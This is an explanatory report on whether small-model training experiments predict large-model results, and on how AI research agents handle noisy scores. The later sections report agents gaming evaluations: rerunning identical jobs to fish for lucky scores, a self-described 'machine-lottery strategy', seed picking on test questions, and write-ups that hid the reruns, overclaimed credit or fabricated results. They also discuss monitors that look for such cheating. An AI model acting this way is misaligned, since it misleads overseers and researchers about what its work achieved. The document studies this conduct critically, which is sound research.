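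## Do ideas that win in small experiments still win in large training runs?

Even if luck, bugs and unequal tuning played no part, the batch-size comparison would show only which script is better for a small model that trains for five minutes on one graphics processor. AI companies usually want to know whether a change would help a model that trains for months on thousands of processors.

### Why labs experiment on small models

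Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Larger models usually train on proportionally more text, so a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million weights, or about 65,000 runs with 4 million. A lab with hundreds of ideas to compare therefore tests nearly all of them in small proxy experiments. Even so, experiments cost more in total than the final training run, according to estimates that Lourie and colleagues cite.

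The simplest way to use a proxy experiment is to assume that the winner at small scale will also win at large scale. Researchers can also train models of several sizes, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the size they care about. They call such a curve a scaling law. The most common form is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from their runs. If they always divide the compute C between weights and tokens in the best way, the formula simplifies to

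loss = E + K/Cᵅ, with α = ab/(a + b)

If a and b are both 0.3, then α is 0.15, and ten times the compute removes 29% of the loss above E.

Small training runs can predict the performance of a large one very accurately. König and colleagues cite a team that did this for a model with 67 billion weights, using models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But the team was predicting the performance of a single training recipe. Choosing between two recipes is harder, because an error that hardly matters when predicting the performance of one recipe can be larger than the difference between the two.

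### A ranking that reverses without any noise

Let C be compute in multiples of the small experiment, and suppose that two methods follow these scaling laws exactly:

new method: loss = 1.70 + 1.45 C^(−0.09)

baseline: loss = 1.70 + 1.50 C^(−0.10)

| Compute (C) | New method's loss | Baseline's loss | New method's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.150 | 3.200 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 2.879 | 2.891 | 0.013 |
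| 30 | 2.768 | 2.768 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 2.658 | 2.646 | −0.012 |
| 1,000 | 2.479 | 2.452 | −0.027 |

The new method starts with a lower loss, but its loss falls slightly more slowly as compute grows, so the curves cross near C = 30. In the small experiment, the baseline would need 40% more compute to match the new method, but at a thousand times the scale, the new method would need 48% more to match the baseline.

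Running more seeds at C = 1 cannot reveal this. The noise floor is 0.005, so one run of each method is enough to show a lead of 0.050, and a hundred more runs would only measure that lead more precisely. Repeating runs at C = 1 is like testing a conjecture about all whole numbers on the same number again and again.

Runs at other sizes give some warning. The lead shrinks from 0.050 at C = 1 to 0.030 at C = 3 and 0.013 at C = 10, which is a reason to hesitate before a large run. But three points aren't enough to tell whether the lead will vanish or level off.

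Curves can also cross the other way, so that an idea loses in small experiments but would win in large ones. A keep-if-better loop discards such an idea without ever testing it at large scale. König and colleagues point to an extreme case, abilities that appear only above a certain model size. Experiments on smaller models can't show whether a change improves these abilities.

### How often the small-scale winner wins again

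Measuring how often reversals happen requires training the large models that proxies are meant to make unnecessary. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for training data in *DataDecide*. They compared 25 data recipes, which are collections of text with different sources and filters. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds per size. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours.

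They then measured decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs of recipes whose small-scale winner also wins at large scale / all pairs

The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. The winner of a pair is the recipe with the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, and at the largest size Magnusson and colleagues also averaged over the three seeds. Comparing models with 150 million weights, which used about 2% of the compute of the largest models, gave the same winner as the largest models for about 80% of pairs, or roughly 240. Coin flips would match on about 150.

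Noise must have caused some of the wrong predictions about closely matched recipes. For some recipes, accuracy on most tests varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, even at a billion weights. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the recipes' curves cross, but found it hard to tell true crossings from noise. More seeds would correct the errors due to noise, but not those due to true crossings.

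Scaling laws could in principle predict that one idea will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at a single model size can't do. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none led to better decisions than a single-size ranking with the same compute. This suggests that the error from fitting and extrapolating the curves cancelled out the benefit of seeing the trend.

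Decision accuracy also depends heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models could rank recipes with 1/100,000 of the largest models' compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, their rankings were hardly better than chance until they used nearly as much compute as the largest models. Scoring small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer helped on several tests, but not on two mathematics tests. On two programming tests, it raised decision accuracy from about chance to 80%. These differences are partly due to each test's signal-to-noise ratio.

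The 80% figure is probably too optimistic for a keep-if-better loop, because it averages over all pairs of recipes, including very different ones, while a loop compares the current recipe with a slightly edited copy. The figure also covers only choices of data, so it could be higher or lower for changes to the optimizer or the model's design.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, also compared training data. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten data sets, some from a single source such as Wikipedia and others assembled by automatic selection methods. For each of six test sets, they calculated how strongly the small models' losses correlated with the largest model's losses across the ten data sets.

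Models with 57 million weights, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest model, generally tracked it closely. Their losses were informative even on tests where their answers were no better than random guesses. Models with 40 million weights, trained with 370 times less compute, tracked it poorly on two of the six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that models this small tend to be poor predictors, but their results support that only for those two tests.

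A high correlation across ten very different data sets doesn't mean the proxy can make fine distinctions. In a second experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to pick individual training examples for the largest model. The benefit started to shrink once the proxy used about four times less compute, though the chosen data still beat a random selection for every proxy they tried. A proxy may therefore need to be larger to choose between two web pages than to tell Wikipedia from web text.

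### Learning rates that change the winner

Magnusson and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and batch size to the model's size, but used the same settings for every data recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that companies training large models choose the data first and then tune the settings to suit it, so they need to know which data will be best after tuning.

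Wang and colleagues show that a small change in learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better. They compared two versions of DCLM, a large collection of web text, one of which had gone through stricter removal of repeated text. They trained models with 125 million weights on each version, using three seeds and two similar, plausible learning rates. The original version won at the lower rate and the stricter version won at the higher one, both on validation loss and on the average of five standard tests. Scale did not cause the reversal, because the models were all the same size.

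A single weight update shows how this can happen. For a small learning rate η, an update lowers the validation loss by approximately

gη − hη²

where g measures how well the update points in a useful direction and h measures the harm from moving too far. Suppose that g is 3 and h is 20 for data set X, while g is 2 and h is 5 for data set Y. At η = 0.01 the improvements are 0.028 and 0.020, so X wins. At η = 0.1 they are 0.10 and 0.15, so Y wins.

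Wang and colleagues propose training the small proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the η² term negligible. They tested this on 23 data recipes in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the large models separately for each recipe. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was below 0.75. At very low rates, it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model.

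The argument about a single update explains why rankings flip, but not why the ranking at a very low learning rate should be the right one. In the example, X wins at very low rates, but with the best learning rate for each data set, Y's improvement is 0.20 and X's is only 0.11. The evidence for the remedy is therefore mainly experimental. Wang and colleagues also prove a supporting theorem, but for random feature models, which are much simpler than transformers.

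The remedy is also limited to choosing data. An agent that wants to know whether a smaller batch or a new optimizer helps can't learn much from runs at a learning rate nobody would use. The largest models in the study, like those in *DataDecide*, had a billion weights, which is still small compared with commercial models.

### How much tuning a small model needs

Lourie and colleagues think researchers distrust small experiments largely because they tune small models too little. They trained models with 4 million to 34 million weights, fitted a scaling law to the best run at each size, and tested it on models with up to 268 million weights. They varied how many random combinations of learning rate, batch size and similar choices they tried at each size.

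| Settings tried per size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | absent |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | visible, but predicts larger models poorly |
| 256 | accurate |

Other choices mattered less. For example, researchers have long argued about which weights to count in N, but all six ways of counting gave a reasonable law.

Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. For models with 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. Researchers who try four settings have a 28% chance of finding at least one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. A margin of 0.1 bits is wide, more than three times the total gain of 0.028 in the autoresearch session.

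Lourie and colleagues also estimate how fast tuning pays off. After M random settings, the expected gap to the best loss shrinks in proportion to

M^(−2/γ)

where γ is the effective number of settings that matter near the optimum. If γ is 4, going from 4 to 256 settings cuts the gap by a factor of 8. If γ is 1, the same search cuts it by a factor of about 4,000. In their experiments γ fell to about 1 as the models grew, which explains why large models are easier to tune.

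Small errors in the settings will matter less in a larger model, which helps anyone who wants to carry a well-tuned method to one. But when a loop tunes a small model, part of its gain may come from correcting settings that would have mattered less in a larger model. That part would shrink with scale even if every run were free of noise. This would look much like the optimizer gains that shrink with model size, where researchers still disagree about the role of tuning.

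### How far a fitted curve can reach

Even with thorough tuning, the scaling laws became less reliable further from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger sizes. At very large scale, nearly all the remaining loss is E, and the estimates of E varied widely between samples. Comparing two methods far beyond the data therefore means comparing two poorly known values of E.

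Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem in their own test case, the placement of normalization layers in transformers. These layers rescale the model's internal signals. The original design placed them after each main step (post-norm), while most current models place them before it (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, and the team wanted to see whether small experiments could have led to the same choice. They trained 1,151 post-norm models and 384 pre-norm models, none with more than 134 million weights, using roughly the compute of a handful of billion-weight runs.

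Pre-norm was ahead over the sizes Lourie and colleagues examined and was easier to tune. But when they fitted a separate E for each design, the curves crossed beyond the largest size tested, with post-norm ahead from there. When they assumed the same E for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. The data were not enough to show which assumption was right. They chose pre-norm because it did better where the curves are most reliable and because a design that is hard to tune is worse in practice. This choice is sensible, but they already knew the accepted answer, and it is less clear what they would have concluded about an open question.

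König and colleagues argue that experiments on proxy models alone can never show that a result carries over to larger models, so someone has to test it with larger experiments. On this view, the claim that a scaling law exists is itself a claim about external validity and needs evidence. They also distinguish transfer across scale from transfer across training recipes. Several of the scaling laws they review held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

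Proxies are still useful, since checking their winners at one larger size takes far less compute than testing every idea there. But each check provides evidence only up to the size tested. In the example with crossing curves, the new method would pass a check with ten times the compute and fail one with a hundred times.

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran such a check on the brief bracket training described earlier, an idea that people had proposed. Earlier studies had tested it on models with at most a billion weights, mostly with fewer than 2 billion training tokens. The average gain over ten tasks was 0.8 points with 500 million weights, 1.4 with a billion and 1.3 with 3 billion, so it did not fade with size. The gain was still positive at 7 billion, though they had the resources to test only one mixture of training text at that size. In a longer comparison with the 3-billion-weight model, the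 bracket training saved at least 21 billion training tokens out of up to 100 billion.

Earlier researchers thought the brackets taught the model something like grammar, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent evidence of this. An idea can therefore transfer even if its inventors misunderstood why it works. A correct explanation would still help predict where the idea will fail. In this case, the gain collapsed when the training text contained no web pages.

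### A method that did not help a production model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested how well ideas found by AI agents transfer. The first study was about weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when only a less capable one can label the training examples. The less capable model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

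In the study, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The score was the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels is right 80% of the time, then a student that is right 70% of the time after training on the teacher's labels scores 0.5.

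Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results and code. They proposed ideas, trained models and sent predictions to a server that returned the score. Their best method scored 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

The score of 0.97 is partly a result of selection. The agents could submit predictions on the test questions as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best, and some used this to pick random seeds that happened to score well. Tests on new tasks are therefore better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods for the chat task to checking mathematical answers and computer code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods.

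| Method | Chat (used in the search) | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second | not given | 0.75 | made results worse |

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports these figures for mathematics and code and notes that 0.47 is still double the human baseline. The second method failed on code because it relies heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which are much weaker for code than for mathematics.

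Finally, Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, partly from how strongly the untrained student prefers one answer over the other, and then trains on the corrected labels. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. On the production data, the untrained student's preferences were too weak to correct the labels much.

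Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew and that the method has no fundamental limit. They had asked the model for only a single letter, A or B, without letting it reason first. But they also think that, more generally, the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents used to develop them.

The failed test is only weak evidence that AI-found ideas don't scale. It tried one method once, and that method did not have the highest score. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the full study it had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so the test cannot separate the effect of scale from that of a new recipe. A gain too small to distinguish from noise may also be real.

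The agents may also have rejected ideas that would work at larger scale. Wen and colleagues report that approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on putting examples in the prompt, mostly failed because these small models were not capable enough. They think such approaches might succeed with more capable ones.

### Methods that held up on larger models

Anthropic's second study, from August 2026, had better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods for further training a small model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, and each method got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

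Chen and colleagues scored each of the agents' methods on three to five benchmarks. They measured how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method therefore had to improve every benchmark to score above zero, which pushed the agents towards methods that work in more than one setting. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark instead, the results did not generalize.

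For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied one leading method per behaviour to a larger model, and all ten improvements persisted. The larger models had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many weights; five had twice as many, and only two had more than four times as many. In four cases, the larger model also came from a different developer, which makes the test harder.

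Chen and colleagues chose the method for the larger model based on which of the leading methods did best on the unseen benchmark, so that benchmark was a selection set for this step, as they acknowledge. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in simulated conversations, but did not use its scores to choose anything. The methods nearly always improved on the untrained model by this measure too, at both model sizes.

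This is good evidence that the methods work on somewhat larger models, but not that they are still the best ones there. Each method was compared with a model that had received no training against the behaviour, so the result shows only that each still has some benefit. A method could drop from first to tenth among the agents' proposals and still pass. A 4.7-fold increase in model size is also small. In the example with crossing curves, the new method would still lead with 4.7 times the compute, and even with 22 times, which is the compute needed if the weights and the training text both grew by a factor of 4.7.

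The methods may also have harmed the model in ways that the study was too small to detect. The agents had to preserve the model's abilities, but each test of those abilities used only 200 or 300 questions. Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that a method could pass unless a score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

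In another experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model. They tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agents experimented on the large model itself, their success isn't evidence that results from small experiments transfer to large models. Working directly on the large model was practical because the winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. Changes to pretraining couldn't be tested this way. The 65% may also be somewhat too high, since the agents used Petri to choose the winner. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models often undergo.

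For pretraining, the best-known evidence comes from autoresearch. In the run of about 700 experiments, the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and the roughly 20 changes it kept also improved a 24-layer model, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Blockchain.News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026) attributes the same claim to a post by Karpathy. With these changes, the larger model needed 1.80 hours of training instead of 2.02 (the 11% speedup mentioned earlier) to match GPT-2, an older language model, on a collection of tests.

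In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and the time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Karpathy explains in a Hacker News comment that some of the gain came from changes to the model's design. This matters because critics had compared autoresearch to older automatic tuning programs, and tuned settings are the kind of improvement most likely to suit only one model size. The leaderboard for nanochat, the project that contains these models, also requires improvements to work in models of different depths.

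Measuring the speedup is a direct check at larger scale, of the kind König and colleagues ask for. It tests whether the new script beats the old one, which was the purpose of the loop. But it covers all the changes together, and some of them may have slowed the larger model down. To find out which ones to keep, someone would have to remove them one at a time and retrain the 24-layer model each time.

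## How do AI agents behave when luck can raise their score?

A loop that keeps the best of many scores overstates its gains even if the agent follows its instructions in good faith. But an agent that decides how many times to run an experiment can also repeat it until the score is good.

Careful researchers repeat runs to measure the noise floor, so an agent can reasonably do the same. The problem arises when it reports the best run instead of the average. The average of 20 runs of the same method is an unbiased estimate of how well it performs, but the best of the 20 is on average 1.9 noise floors too good. This is an extreme case of the winner's curse, because all the candidates are the same method and the best run's lead over the others comes entirely from luck.

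### InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave two leading models this opportunity in a test called InnovationEval. The models had to invent a post-training technique (a way to train a model further after pretraining) that beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the first results.

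The two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to do the whole project alone, from thinking of ideas to deciding when to stop.

Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method that followed the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to.

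When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The transcripts show both models recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. Epoch did not count the resulting gains.

A reader could not have learned this from the write-ups. Fable 5's mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's left them out. Both described their techniques in detail, although the techniques did little. Both also barely acknowledged earlier work, although the models' own reasoning shows that the techniques were based on it. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reader could have checked every sentence against the results, found them all accurate, and still drawn the wrong conclusion.

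Epoch thinks the reruns are probably reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. But Owen and Bye think it is unclear how much the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The transcripts suggest that the models weren't simply ignorant of the statistics, but they don't show whether the models thought the reruns were forbidden.

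Newer models released before Epoch finished its report did not match SDPO's score, although their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. Fable 5 also failed to match SDPO's score when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

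The later runs suggest that carrying out a known idea was itself a bottleneck. Fable 5.1 made the opposite error to fishing for a good score when it took a few bad results as evidence against a method that works and gave up. InnovationEval has so far covered only one technique, so its percentages are a poor guide to how the models would do on other research problems. The reruns are stronger evidence because two models from different companies did the same thing.

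### The machine lottery

The AI company Fulcrum asked agents to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible, and described the results in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Fable 5 made a real improvement by training on smaller images at first. When Fulcrum ran the program 200 times, the change cut training time from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, or 7.6%, but the improvement measured during the agents' sessions had been 22.0%.

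Luck accounts for some of the difference. The scoring system's machines varied in speed, and in some sessions Fable 5 submitted the same program repeatedly, hoping to get a fast one. It called this its "machine-lottery strategy", and one session had about 60 rounds of it. For the best solution, the real gain was 0.15 seconds, and fast machines could have taken another 0.04 seconds off the claimed time. Some of the difference also came from changes to what the clock measured.

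Fable 5 called only its other speedups "genuine". Fulcrum concludes that the model seemed to know the lottery did not make training more efficient, but did not seem to think of it as cheating. In one final report, Fable 5 listed the "machine-lottery campaign" among its achievements. It was more open there than in its write-up for Epoch, but it also claimed credit for parts of the program it had been given at the start.

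The instructions probably contributed to this behavior. Fable 5 often began the less legitimate work just after it had finished what it considered the real work and the system had told it to keep going. Under its instructions, only its best score would count, and it had to continue until its budget ran out. An agent with no good ideas left can follow those instructions by collecting lucky scores.

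### Seed picking and submission caps

Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case of seed picking in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. An agent trained models with many seeds, used the one with the best test score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Each generation built on a model already selected on the test questions, so the test score became less and less independent of the training.

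Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made the problem worse. They report that capping submissions suppressed the behaviour only at very strict limits, such as about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and returned to the same tactics.

Caps do so little against seed picking partly because the best score's average excess shrinks slowly as the number of candidates falls. With equally good candidates, cutting the number from 1,000 to 100 lowers that excess only from 3.2 to 2.5 noise floors, and cutting it to 10 still leaves 1.5. A cap of 10 would also give an honest agent very little feedback.

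The agents also found several other ways to score well without solving the intended problem. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent such shortcuts, but none of them predicted the ones the agents found. When the researchers tried to block some, the agents found others.

In Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, the agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions. Claude Opus 4.8, which also powered the agents, then read about 1,600 transcripts of their work and found cheating attempts in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that this was most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

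The rate is low per transcript but not per search. The 1,600 transcripts cover ten behaviours, with an average of about four attempts per behaviour. One successful attempt is enough to give a keep-if-better loop a false best score, although the follow-up had other safeguards that might have stopped attempts from succeeding.

A monitor that looks for cheating also won't remove the bias that comes from picking the best of many noisy results, which is present even when no agent tries to cheat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' best score for each behaviour is too high because it was the maximum of roughly 150 such results.

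### Agents that check their own results

Agents don't always exploit noise. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reports on 153 sessions in which 18 models tried to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. In earlier sessions, some models had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. Prime Intellect then required eight runs, on seeds the agent could not change, with an average loss slightly below the target. A recipe that only just reached the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

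Under this rule, a separate model audited every session hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports. Prime Intellect then stopped the hourly audits. It expects the best models not to abuse the test even without the rule, but the audits can't confirm that because the rule had removed the easiest opportunity to abuse it.

Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 sessions the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on that estimate. These sessions were concentrated among the best results. The stronger models tested borderline changes on three seeds and used all eight only when the likely gain justified it. They also revisited accepted changes and removed those that no longer helped. A simple loop that keeps any change that improves the score never does this.

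Weaker models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one seed, or treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Handling noise well may have caused the more capable models' better results, but they would probably have done better for other reasons too.

The largest body of evidence for good conduct comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Most studies trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion weights, so others could check the results by running code.

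*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. We would expect a higher share if most agents had rerun their experiments until they worked.

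Agents in this community got as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, so they had less to gain from a lucky score than in InnovationEval or Fulcrum's test. That may explain much of the difference in behaviour, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results, may also be unusual. When two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with human ones, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from that laboratory.

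The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Such a ledger is a good defence against invented numbers but not against seed picking, because the best of 20 scores also comes from a real output file. To detect the selection, an auditor would need to know about the other 19 runs.

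Some conclusions were also unsound even when the numbers were accurate. In 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results, a non-significant difference was taken as proof of no effect. At one point the agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

### Reading the code as well as the paper

One of the laboratories in the 936-agent study founded a journal with an agent as editor. While the referees were unavailable, the editor began reading the code of three submissions, and within 15 minutes it found a mismatch between code and claims in each. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

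Referees who saw only the text did much worse. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions discussed the limitation. Maier also reports that an editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into tests and ran them on the deposited data. The tests overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones, so the editor had to run them to learn which major criticisms were fatal.

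*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such problems occur. Three coding agents each made three attempts at writing a paper on each of 13 computer science topics, producing 117 papers. The same agents then reviewed every paper, including their own, with access to its code and logs, and two of the researchers audited each paper by hand.

| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
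|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match its code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments or components missing | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The third row includes papers that compared methods using only one random seed. These agents did not have to search for a lucky result, since a single run could produce one. Codex's papers were the most faithful to their results, but many were small pilot studies in which Codex acknowledged having little evidence. Faster graphics processors did not improve Codex's papers, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the papers' weaknesses more to the design of the experiments than to a lack of compute.

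Zhang and colleagues call the mismatches in the first row fabricated results, and Kimi Code did invent some results and report baselines it had never run. But the category also includes settings in the text that differ from those in the code. *Beyond the Text* (2026), a study of automated checks on agents' papers, notes that such inconsistencies can arise without any intent to deceive when an agent keeps revising its paper, code and settings.

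An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewers who also saw the code scored them 0.85 points lower, but these were different reviewers, so access to the code may not explain the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. Developers have since replaced all three models, and the agents differed so much that no single rate would have described "AI agents" even at the time.

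### Resubmitting a wrong proof

An agent gains nothing by submitting the same proof to a proof checker again. With experiments, testing one useless idea many times is as likely to produce a pass as testing many useless ideas once each. If each attempt is an independent experiment with a 5% chance of passing, a useless idea has a 40% chance of passing at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

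Lean's kernel gives the same result every time it checks the same proof, so resubmitting a wrong proof that it has rejected won't get it accepted. A proof that exploits a bug in the kernel passes the first time.

An agent can revise a failed proof until it passes and show only the final version. This is legitimate in mathematics because earlier failures don't weaken an accepted proof, so readers don't need to know about them. In an experiment, the number of attempts changes how much a good score means, which is why Epoch had to read the models' transcripts.

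Fixed seeds make an experiment more like a proof check, because rerunning the same script gives nearly the same score. But any change to the script can shift the score by chance, even with the same seeds, so an agent that submits many slightly different scripts still gets many noisy scores.

The more varied the wrong proofs an agent tries, the more likely one is to pass a proof checker by exploiting a bug in the checker or an error in the formal statement, as some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's solutions did. Once developers fix a bug in the checker, they can expose such a proof by checking it again, which usually takes little computing. To expose a lucky experiment, they have to retrain the model with new seeds, often several times.

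## Can a model be trained on experiment outcomes as if they were proofs?

In the studies described so far, agents learned from their results only within a project, because their weights stayed the same. A lucky score could mislead one search without affecting the next. But developers can also train the model on the results, so that it proposes better ideas in future. The model's reward for an idea, called the execution reward, is then the score of the experiment that tested it, and errors in that score can affect every later project.

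### Self-training with a proof checker

In mathematics, developers can start with a large collection of formal statements and a model that can prove some theorems. The model writes many proofs of each statement, and the proof checker rejects the wrong ones, so nobody has to write or grade a proof. The developers then train the model on the accepted proofs, and the improved model tries again, including on statements it couldn't prove before.

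Frequent failure does little harm because failed attempts never enter the training data. If the model proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of producing at least one proof. A theorem with no successful attempt contributes nothing, so the collection has to include some statements the model can already prove occasionally.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In two of them, models trained without an answer key. One study rewarded the model for matching its own most common answer to each problem. Within about 260 training steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the reward kept rising. The other study used the most common answer only if Lean accepted a proof of it. One of its models averaged 35.40 over nine tests, compared with 35.56 after training with the true answers.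 But only 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct, because a program first had to translate each one into a formal statement.

Self-training can also teach the model to exploit flaws in the checker. If the checker accepts a proof that relies on a bug, the developers train the model on that proof along with the correct ones.

### Replacing the checker with an experiment

Suppose that a share p of a model's ideas are good, and that an experiment accepts good ideas with probability t and bad ones with probability f. Developers train the model on the accepted ideas. If it then proposes good and bad ideas in the same proportion as in its training data, each round changes the odds of a good idea to

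new odds = (t/f) × p/(1 − p)

As calculated earlier, t is 0.76 and f is 0.5 when each arm has one run and the true effect equals the noise floor. The table starts from a model whose ideas are good 5% of the time.

| Verifier | Runs per arm in each round | Good ideas after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run (t = 0.76, f = 0.5) | 1 | 7% | 11% | 50% |
| Test at the 5% level (t = 0.8, f = 0.05) | 13 | 46% | 93% | over 99% |
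| Proof checker (f close to 0) | none | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

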